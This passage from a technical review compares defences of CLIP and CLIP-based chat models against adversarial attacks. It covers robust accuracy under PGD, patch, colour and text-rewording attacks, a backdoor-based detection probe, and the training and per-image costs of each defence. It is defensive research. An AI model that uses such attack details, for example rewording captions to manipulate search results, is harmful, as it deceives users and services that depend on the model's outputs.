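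TTC's and ET3's better results against targeted attacks largely disappear with automatic PGD, which lowers them to 6.2% and 2.3%. *Backdoor as Probe* changes by less than three points for each of the three aims. This suggests that it can withstand an unfamiliar attack, but the test doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar images, because it used ImageNet, the dataset on which Wang and colleagues built the probe. The large drops in the previous table came from averages over many datasets, so unfamiliar images and an unfamiliar attack may be harder to handle together than separately.

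### Attacks without the usual pixel limit

A limit on the change to each pixel value is only one way to restrict an attack. An L2 limit restricts the perturbation's total length instead:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ ε₂

Changing every value in an image of 150,528 values by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 6.1. An attacker with the same L2 budget could instead change only 37 values, each from 0 to 1. Blur, noise and cropping may affect this concentrated attack quite differently from the evenly spread one.

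Attacks with the same name can use different limits. Xing and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack limiting each pixel's change to 1/255, while Kim and Um describe their version as L2-bounded, so accuracies under the two attacks are not directly comparable.

Nie and colleagues tested CSR and TTC against two attacks that are not limited to small pixel changes. One places an adversarial pattern in a 32 by 32 pixel corner, about 2% of the image. This attack reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0%, while CSR reached 57.3% and TTC 30.0%. Blurring suppresses most of the patch's fine pattern but preserves the broad content of the image, so CSR's guide remains useful.

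The other attack adjusts the colours of the whole image. It reduced accuracy to 2.2% for CLIP, 6.4% for TTC and 3.7% for CSR, whose blurred guide keeps the altered colours. Neither test included fine-tuned encoders or prompt tuning, so the results do not show which group of methods is most robust.

### Satellite images, tissue images and fine distinctions

Average accuracy hides large differences between datasets. Kim and Um tested several defences on a ViT-L/14 against 100-step PGD at 4/255. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

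| Dataset | CLIP without defence | R-TPT | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 95.2 / 0.1 | 95.7 / 88.2 | 93.5 / 9.9 | 94.1 / 92.7 |
| Pets | 93.1 / 0.0 | 93.7 / 72.9 | 92.2 / 6.4 | 93.6 / 87.0 |
| Car models | 76.8 / 0.0 | 77.2 / 49.1 | 74.6 / 3.2 | 74.6 / 69.8 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 55.1 / 0.0 | 44.3 / 20.4 | 45.9 / 0.1 | 47.5 / 25.6 |

Under attack, R-TPT keeps 92% of its clean accuracy on everyday objects, 64% on car models and 46% on satellite images. Car models differ in small details, so a slight error in an image's embedding can make it match the wrong class better. All three defences also lower clean accuracy on satellite images by at least seven points. Kim and Um warn that MAC's alterations may not suit medical or satellite images, because different changes would preserve the meaning of those images.

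Fine-tuned encoders do no better on satellite images. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA correctly classified 16.6% of clean EuroSAT images and 12.0% of attacked ones. EuroSAT has ten classes, so guessing would give about 10%. ΔCLIP was trained on a much wider range of web images, but its robust accuracy on EuroSAT was only 5.0%.

*Backdoor as Probe* loses almost no accuracy under attack on EuroSAT, with 42.2% clean and 42.0% robust accuracy at 1/255, but only the images in this test were unfamiliar. The attack was ordinary PGD with the same budget and number of steps that Wang and colleagues used to build the probe.

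The PCAM results provide almost no evidence about robustness on medical images. Undefended CLIP scores between 48% and 52% on clean PCAM images, depending on the model, which is no better than guessing between the two classes. An attack can still push its accuracy close to zero by reversing its correct guesses. A defence that ignored the image and always gave the same answer would restore robust accuracy to about 50%. TTC's reported gain of 52.8 points on PCAM is therefore no evidence that it recovers medical information. Testing that would require a model that classifies clean PCAM images better than chance.

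Milder changes in the data cause fewer problems. Malik and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet and four variants, including sketches and artistic renditions. ReACT-CLIP averaged 45.8% clean accuracy and between 41.3% and 43.0% robust accuracy at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. SS-TPT had higher clean accuracy (50.7%), but its robust accuracy fell from 39.8% to 10.4% over the same range.

### Larger and smaller CLIP models

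Developers often choose a defence's settings on one CLIP model and then reuse them on others. The next table shows how robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255, averaged over 16 datasets, changes with the model. The figures come from Wang et al. and Nie et al., and some combine the papers' averages for groups of datasets.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 37.6 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
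| TTC | 30.9 | 24.5 | 28.8 |
| CSR | 40.6 | 58.1 | 64.7 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | 49.2 | 52.3 | 54.9 |

(The last figure for *Backdoor as Probe* may contain a misprint, because its paper gives 62.4% on general objects for both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.)

R-TPT and CSR gain more than 20 points of robust accuracy between the smallest model and the largest. Both rely on how well CLIP recognises altered or blurred copies of an image, and a larger model probably recognises them better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, R-TPT rises from 35.1% with ViT-B/32 to 82.1% with ViT-L/14, while TTC falls from 43.3% to 18.4% and *Backdoor as Probe* from 63.1% to 53.7%. A ranking based on ViT-B/32 can therefore reverse on ViT-L/14.

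TTC's settings transfer particularly badly. Kim and Um tested counterattack sizes of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 against attacks at 4/255 on ten datasets. TTC's robust accuracy was 6.8%, 3.9% and 1.3% with ViT-B/32, and 4.6%, 0.8% and 25.8% with ViT-L/14. Kim and Um attribute this to TTC's gate, which measures how far random noise moves the embedding. The noise has the same limit as the counterattack, so changing that limit also changes which images fall below the gate's fixed threshold of 0.2. MAC, which has no such gate, improved from 33.7% to 46.2% with ViT-B/32 and from 57.3% to 64.3% with ViT-L/14.

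A larger model made FARE about ten points more robust on unseen datasets, but a developer who changes the model has to repeat the fine-tuning.

### When the attacker changes the text

The defences described so far assume that only the image is under attack. CLIP's answer depends just as much on the text, because the score is cos(φ(x), t), where φ(x) is the image's embedding and t is the text's. If an attacker changes the wording but not the image, the text embedding becomes t′ and the score becomes cos(φ(x), t′). A gate that inspects the image does not detect this attack, and even a perfect image correction would only return the original φ(x), so the error would remain.

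Encoders tuned with TeCoA or FARE have the same gap, since both methods leave the text encoder unchanged. COLA could even make it worse, because it uses the class texts as a reference for correcting the image's embedding, and altered texts would make that reference wrong.

MMCoA (multimodal contrastive adversarial training), from *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024), trains both encoders instead. During training, it attacks the images and the texts. In outline, its loss is

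L_MMCoA = L(attacked image, clean text) + L(clean image, attacked text)

L is low when an image and its own text match each other better than they match other texts and images. The first term resembles TeCoA's loss and makes the image encoder more robust. The second does the same for the text encoder. An attacker has to change text by replacing words or characters, because text consists of separate words and cannot be shifted by a small amount such as 1/255.

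In ordinary zero-shot classification, the operator writes the class names, so an outsider usually can't change them. Robustness to altered text matters more in image search, where strangers may supply the captions. For example, a seller could reword a caption so that an unrelated product appears in the results, without changing the photograph.

### Chat models and other tasks

A chat model such as LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder. A robust image encoder can replace the original if its outputs are similar enough to the original's for the language model to use. FARE meets this condition because its training keeps clean embeddings close to CLIP's. In the *Double Visual Defense* tests, switching to a FARE encoder raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions about attacked images from 0.3% to 30.5% at 4/255, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by about five points.

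Many test-time defences can't be applied directly to chat models such as LLaVA because they need a list of classes. R-TPT, TAPT and T-VSS lower the entropy of CLIP's class probabilities, and COLA matches the image with descriptions of each class. A chat model writes an open-ended answer, so there is no such list. One could supply a general vocabulary, as Mirza and colleagues did for ET3 with about 21,000 labels, but then the correction depends on how well those labels fit the image. Tuning CLIP's text prompt would have no effect because LLaVA doesn't use it.

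Corrections to the image itself transfer more easily because any model can process the corrected image. TTC, CSR and *Backdoor as Probe* need no class texts for their corrections.

*Backdoor as Probe* improved LLaVA's captions of attacked images only slightly. Wang and colleagues attacked 100 photographs at 16/255 and had a language model rate how closely the resulting captions matched the expected meaning, with 100 set as the score of undefended LLaVA on clean images. The defence raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 under M-Attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under FOA-Attack. TTC raised it by less than three points under either attack, and ET3 lowered it slightly. On clean images, *Backdoor as Probe* barely changed the score, at 99.9, while TTC lowered it to 84.4 and ET3 to 87.2.

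Nie and colleagues tested CSR on 300 photographs attacked with V-Attack at 16/255, using an encoder of the kind LLaVA contains. CSR raised LLaVA's score from 21.3 to 64.3 for captions and from 22.6 to 65.6 for answers to questions. TTC raised the same scores to only 24.1 and 27.3. TTC's small gain may be due to the 4/255 limit on its correction, a quarter of the attack's budget, although CSR has the same limit.

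CSR also worked on Qwen2.5-VL, a chat model with a separately trained image encoder. Under M-Attack, CSR raised captioning accuracy from 18% to 57%, while TTC raised it to 21%. Using a blurred copy as the target therefore seems to matter more than the size of the correction, although the CSR and *Backdoor as Probe* experiments used different photographs and some different models.

These scores do not show that CSR protects a chat model better than FARE does, because the attack on the FARE version evidently targeted FARE's own weights, while the attacks on CSR did not account for its correction.

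Nie and colleagues also applied CSR to segmentation, in which the model assigns a class to every part of an image. An attack at 4/255 lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 37.7% to 20.8%. CSR brought it back to 37.5%, whereas TTC raised it to 21.9%. CSR needs no changes for this task because it corrects the image before the model compares any region with the class texts.

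## What each kind of defence costs to train and to run

A defender pays for training once per model, and for extra computation on every image. If training takes T seconds of GPU time and the defence adds t seconds per image, the total for N images is

total cost = T + N × t

Fine-tuning the encoder takes a lot of compute but adds none per image. R-TPT needs no training, but it takes a lot of compute to run because it tunes a new prompt for each image. Which method uses less compute overall depends on how many images the system will process before its owner replaces the model.

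### Training on attacked images

Each PGD step takes one forward pass through the encoder and one backward pass to the pixels. The steps can't run in parallel, because each starts from the image that the previous one altered. An attack of k steps therefore adds k forward and k backward passes to every batch. The weight update takes one more of each, and ordinary training needs only those two. By this count, training with two-step attacks takes three times as much compute as ordinary training, and training with ten-step attacks takes 11 times as much.

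The true multiple is somewhat lower. A backward pass that updates weights takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, and roughly half of that goes into gradients for the weights, which an attack doesn't need. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, an attack step takes two and a weight update takes three. Training with k attack steps then takes (2k + 3)/3 times as much compute as usual, or 2.3 times for two steps and 7.7 times for ten.

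The next table applies the simpler count to four training recipes from earlier sections. One pass here means forward and backward together.

| Training run | Images processed, with repeats | Attack steps | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT on UCF101, 4 images per class | 20,200 | 3 | 81,000 |
| FARE on ImageNet | 2.6 million | 10 | 28 million |
| TeCoA on ImageNet, original recipe | 12.8 million | 2 | 38 million |
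| ΔCLIP on web images | 5.8 billion | 2 to 4 | 18 billion |

Sheng and colleagues timed the APT run on UCF101 at 208 seconds for 50 epochs on RTX 3090 graphics cards. The run used only 404 labelled images, four for each of the dataset's 101 classes of human actions. The time evidently excludes training the TeCoA encoder that APT needs.

At about 2.6 milliseconds per pass, FARE's 28 million passes would take roughly 20 hours on one such card with ViT-B/32. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because APT spends time on the text encoder and FARE computes gradients for the image encoder's weights. ViT-L/14 divides an image into five times as many patches and has more than three times as many weights, so it needs about 18 times the computation, or a few hundred hours on the same card. Su and Balogh call adversarial fine-tuning "prohibitively costly", which seems exaggerated for the small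 models in most of these papers, including their own.

Adversarial pre-training takes far more computation than fine-tuning. Training ΔCLIP took roughly 500 times as much as tuning a ViT-L/14 with FARE, after allowing for ΔCLIP's larger encoder and its changing image sizes. Few organisations could repeat that, but anyone who downloads a published robust encoder can skip this training.

Training-time defences can also increase the computation needed per image if they use a larger model. FARE is more robust with ViT-L/14 than with ViT-B/32, but each classification then takes 18 times the computation. Fine-tuning adds no computation at inference only if the defender would have used the same model anyway.

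### Time per image and robust accuracy

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues timed several test-time defences on an RTX 4090. The table lists these times with average robust accuracy on 16 datasets, for CLIP ViT-B/16 under ten-step PGD at 1/255. The row for CSR, which corrects an image using a blurred copy, comes from Nie and colleagues, who used the same type of GPU and attack settings. Both teams generated their attacks without accounting for the defences, so the accuracies may not hold against an attacker who knows which defence is in use.

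| Method | Time per image (ms) | GPU-hours added per million images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 3.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| TTE | 5.4 | 0.6 | 23.7 |
| CSR | 15.2 | 3.3 | 58.1 |
| ET3 | 23.4 | 5.6 | 19.6 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | 30.6 | 7.6 | 52.3 |
| Anti-adversary | 32.4 | 8.1 | 34.4 |
| TTC | 34.2 | 8.6 | 24.5 |
| R-TPT | 176.3 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| Hedge Defense | 186.9 | 51.0 | 11.0 |

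Slower methods are not reliably more robust. Hedge Defense takes the longest because it runs 20 gradient steps at about 9 ms each, and it protects least because those steps optimise an objective poorly suited to ordinary CLIP. TTE embeds nine views of the image in only 1.6 times the time CLIP needs for one, because a GPU can process several images almost as quickly as one.

Nie and colleagues measured 48.9% robust accuracy for a FARE encoder tuned on ImageNet, evidently on perturbations computed against plain CLIP. That is close to R-TPT's result, and FARE adds no time per image, but its clean accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 63.3% for R-TPT.

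The two papers report the same clean-image times for CLIP and five of the defences, which Nie and colleagues published first, so the papers are not independent measurements of speed. The average times differ only for TTC and Hedge Defense, where Nie and colleagues seem to have made small arithmetic errors.

### Why R-TPT takes 4 or 250 times as long as CLIP

Other researchers have reported very different ratios for the same methods. All times below are in milliseconds per image.

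| Reported by | GPU and CLIP model | CLIP | TTC | R-TPT | R-TPT relative to CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SS-TPT* (2026) | A100, ResNet-50 | 430 | 490 | 1,670 | 4 times |
| Wang and colleagues | RTX 4090, ViT-B/16 | 3.4 | 34.2 | 176 | 52 times |
| Kim and Um | A100, ViT-B/32 | 60 | 80 | 6,730 | 112 times |
| Su and Balogh | RTX A6000, ViT-B/32 | 3.6 | 20.7 | 916 | 252 times |

Batching explains part of the spread. CLIP and TTC can process many users' images together, and Kim and Um ran their experiments in batches of 128. R-TPT has to tune a separate prompt for each image, which Kim and Um say prevents batching. The experiments in the *SS-TPT* paper ran TTC on one image at a time, without this advantage. CLIP itself took 430 ms in those experiments, more than 100 times what Wang and colleagues measured. That time must include a large fixed overhead, which makes every defence's slowdown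 relative to CLIP look smaller.

But batching can't explain the gap between 52 and 252, because CLIP took almost the same time in both studies. R-TPT took five times as long in Su and Balogh's test, even though they used a smaller model. A likely reason is that its 64 views are often prepared on the CPU instead of the GPU. In the *SS-TPT* experiments, a plain average over 64 views took 1,380 ms, and R-TPT's prompt tuning and weighting added only 290 ms. Kim and Um measured 6,680 ms for MTA, which combines up to 128 views without any tuning. R-TPT's time therefore depends heavily on how quickly a system can crop and alter images.

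Using fewer views is the easiest way to speed up R-TPT. Sheng and colleagues cut its time on UCF101 from 580 to 200 ms by using 16 views instead of 64, and robust accuracy fell only from 41.0% to 40.0%. *SS-TPT* gives more weight to views whose predictions stay stable under small changes and whose embeddings resemble those of the other views. With 15 altered views, it reached 81.0% robust accuracy on Caltech101 in 740 ms, while R-TPT reached 79.8% with 63 altered views.

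ATAC needs no gradients. Su and Balogh measured 18.4 ms per image, about five times as long as CLIP takes. This is roughly what one would expect, since ATAC embeds each image and five altered copies.

### Purification in the embedding and in pixels

Zhang and colleagues timed their defence, CLIPure, on 100 small CIFAR-10 images with an RTX 4090. CLIPure-Cos took 1.14 times as long as CLIP because its ten steps change only a single vector, but they later found it nearly useless as a defence. CLIPure-Diff, which uses part of an image generator, took 28 times as long.

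DiffPure, an older method, adds noise to the image itself, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It took 2.22 seconds per image, about 6,200 times as long as CLIP. A million images would take more than 600 GPU-hours.

The multiples are large partly because Zhang and colleagues recorded only 0.36 ms for CLIP, about a tenth of the time in the *Backdoor as Probe* comparison on the same type of GPU. Against that slower baseline, DiffPure would take about 660 times as long as CLIP, and CLIPure-Diff about three times as long. Absolute times are therefore better than ratios for comparing papers, although they also depend on the hardware.

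### How a gate changes the cost

The average times for *Backdoor as Probe* and CSR assume that half of all images are attacked. Both methods correct only the images that their gates flag, so clean images pass through quickly. With q again as the share of inputs that are attacked,

average time = (1 − q) × time for clean images + q × time for attacked images

The table gives the results in milliseconds.

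| Share of inputs attacked | *Backdoor as Probe* | CSR | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8 | 4.2 | 33.2 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 6.4 | 33.4 |
| 50% | 30.6 | 15.2 | 34.2 |
| 100% | 57.4 | 26.2 | 35.1 |

When 1% of inputs are attacked, *Backdoor as Probe* averages 4.3 ms per image instead of 30.6 ms, and adds about 15 GPU-minutes per million images instead of 7.6 hours. TTC also has a gate, but it takes almost as long on clean images as on attacked ones. The code probably runs the counterattack on every image and discards the result if the gate doesn't flag the image.

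The figure of 4.3 ms is probably too low for a real system because it is based on a very low false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 ms for detection and 53.94 ms for correction, so their average of 3.75 ms for clean images implies that the gate flagged only about 0.4% of them. But they set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean ImageNet images. At that rate, clean images would average about 6.3 ms, and the overall average with 1% attacked would be about 6.8 ms, which is still far less time than TTC or R-TPT takes.

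A gate also lets an attacker slow a service down by flooding it with images that trigger the correction, even if none of them is misclassified. An image that triggers *Backdoor as Probe* takes 15 times as long as one that doesn't, and one that triggers CSR takes about six times as long. A service with strict time limits therefore has to plan for the slow case or cap the number of corrections.

### When training pays for itself

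Training pays for itself once the time that a test-time defence would have added equals the time spent on training:

N = T / t

Sheng and colleagues report APT's training time (208 seconds) and R-TPT's time per image (0.58 seconds) on the same dataset. APT takes less total time once there are more than about 360 images to classify, or 1,040 if R-TPT uses 16 views. Its robust accuracy is almost the same (39.4% compared with 41.0% for R-TPT). This comparison assumes that a TeCoA encoder is already available.

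A defender who has to tune the encoder as well needs a much larger workload. With the rough estimate of 20 hours for FARE on ViT-B/32, the break-even points are:

| Alternative to fine-tuning | Added time per image | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| R-TPT, 64 views, RTX 3090 | 580 ms | about 125,000 images |
| TTC, RTX 4090 | 31 ms | about 2.3 million images |
| *Backdoor as Probe*, 1% attacked, RTX 4090 | 0.9 ms | about 80 million images |

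(The first row counts R-TPT's whole running time, since CLIP's share is negligible. The other rows compare training on one type of card with inference on a faster one, so they are even rougher.)

A large image-hosting service could pass any of these thresholds within days. For a laboratory that classifies a few thousand images a month, fine-tuning would never save as much GPU time as it used, even compared with R-TPT. With a well-gated correction, the amount of computation hardly matters for most users, so accuracy should be the basis for choosing a defence.

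### Memory, labels and new base models

Tuning on each image takes memory as well as time, because backpropagation has to store the network's intermediate values. Kim and Um measured the GPU memory each method needed per image, beyond what was already in use before inference.

| Method | Memory per image (GB) |
|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 0.18 |
| TTC | 0.25 |
| MAC | 0.27 |
| R-TPT | 1.89 |
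| TAPT | 8.87 |

R-TPT needs ten times as much memory as CLIP. TAPT needs even more because it also tunes prompts inside the image encoder, so it has to store values for the image views. TAPT's measured memory use is somewhat inflated because Kim and Um ran it on the larger ViT-B/16 and apparently used ViT-B/32 for the other methods. A 24 GB card could run about 12 R-TPT processes at once, but only two TAPT processes. A fine-tuned encoder needs no more memory than the CLIP model it replaces.

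The methods also differ in their need for labelled data. TeCoA needs labels but FARE can use any collection of images, so the need for labels, which Kim and Um list as a drawback of adversarial fine-tuning, does not apply to every such method. APT needs labels for each new task, although four images per class were enough in the timed run. R-TPT, TTC and CSR need no labelled images to run.

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues report that implanting the probe takes 2.7 ms. That figure almost certainly excludes the time needed to attack the 1,000 ImageNet images used to make the probe, which requires 10,000 forward and backward passes. At roughly 10 ms per gradient step, as in their other timings, the attack would still take less than two minutes.

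The defender must repeat the one-off work whenever they switch to a new base model. Fine-tuned weights fit only one architecture, and a learned prompt works only with the text encoder it was trained with. TAPT needs new starting prompts and ImageNet statistics. Kim and Um ran TAPT on ViT-B/16 because the precomputed values it needs existed only for that model.

If the base model changes every year, FARE needs about 20 more hours of training on ViT-B/32 each time, and the break-even count restarts from zero. R-TPT, TTC and CSR need no retraining, but the thresholds and step counts of TTC and CSR may not suit the new model. Checking these settings requires attacking test images on that model. With 10,000 images and 100-step PGD, this takes a million forward and backward passes, about 1/28 of a FARE training run.
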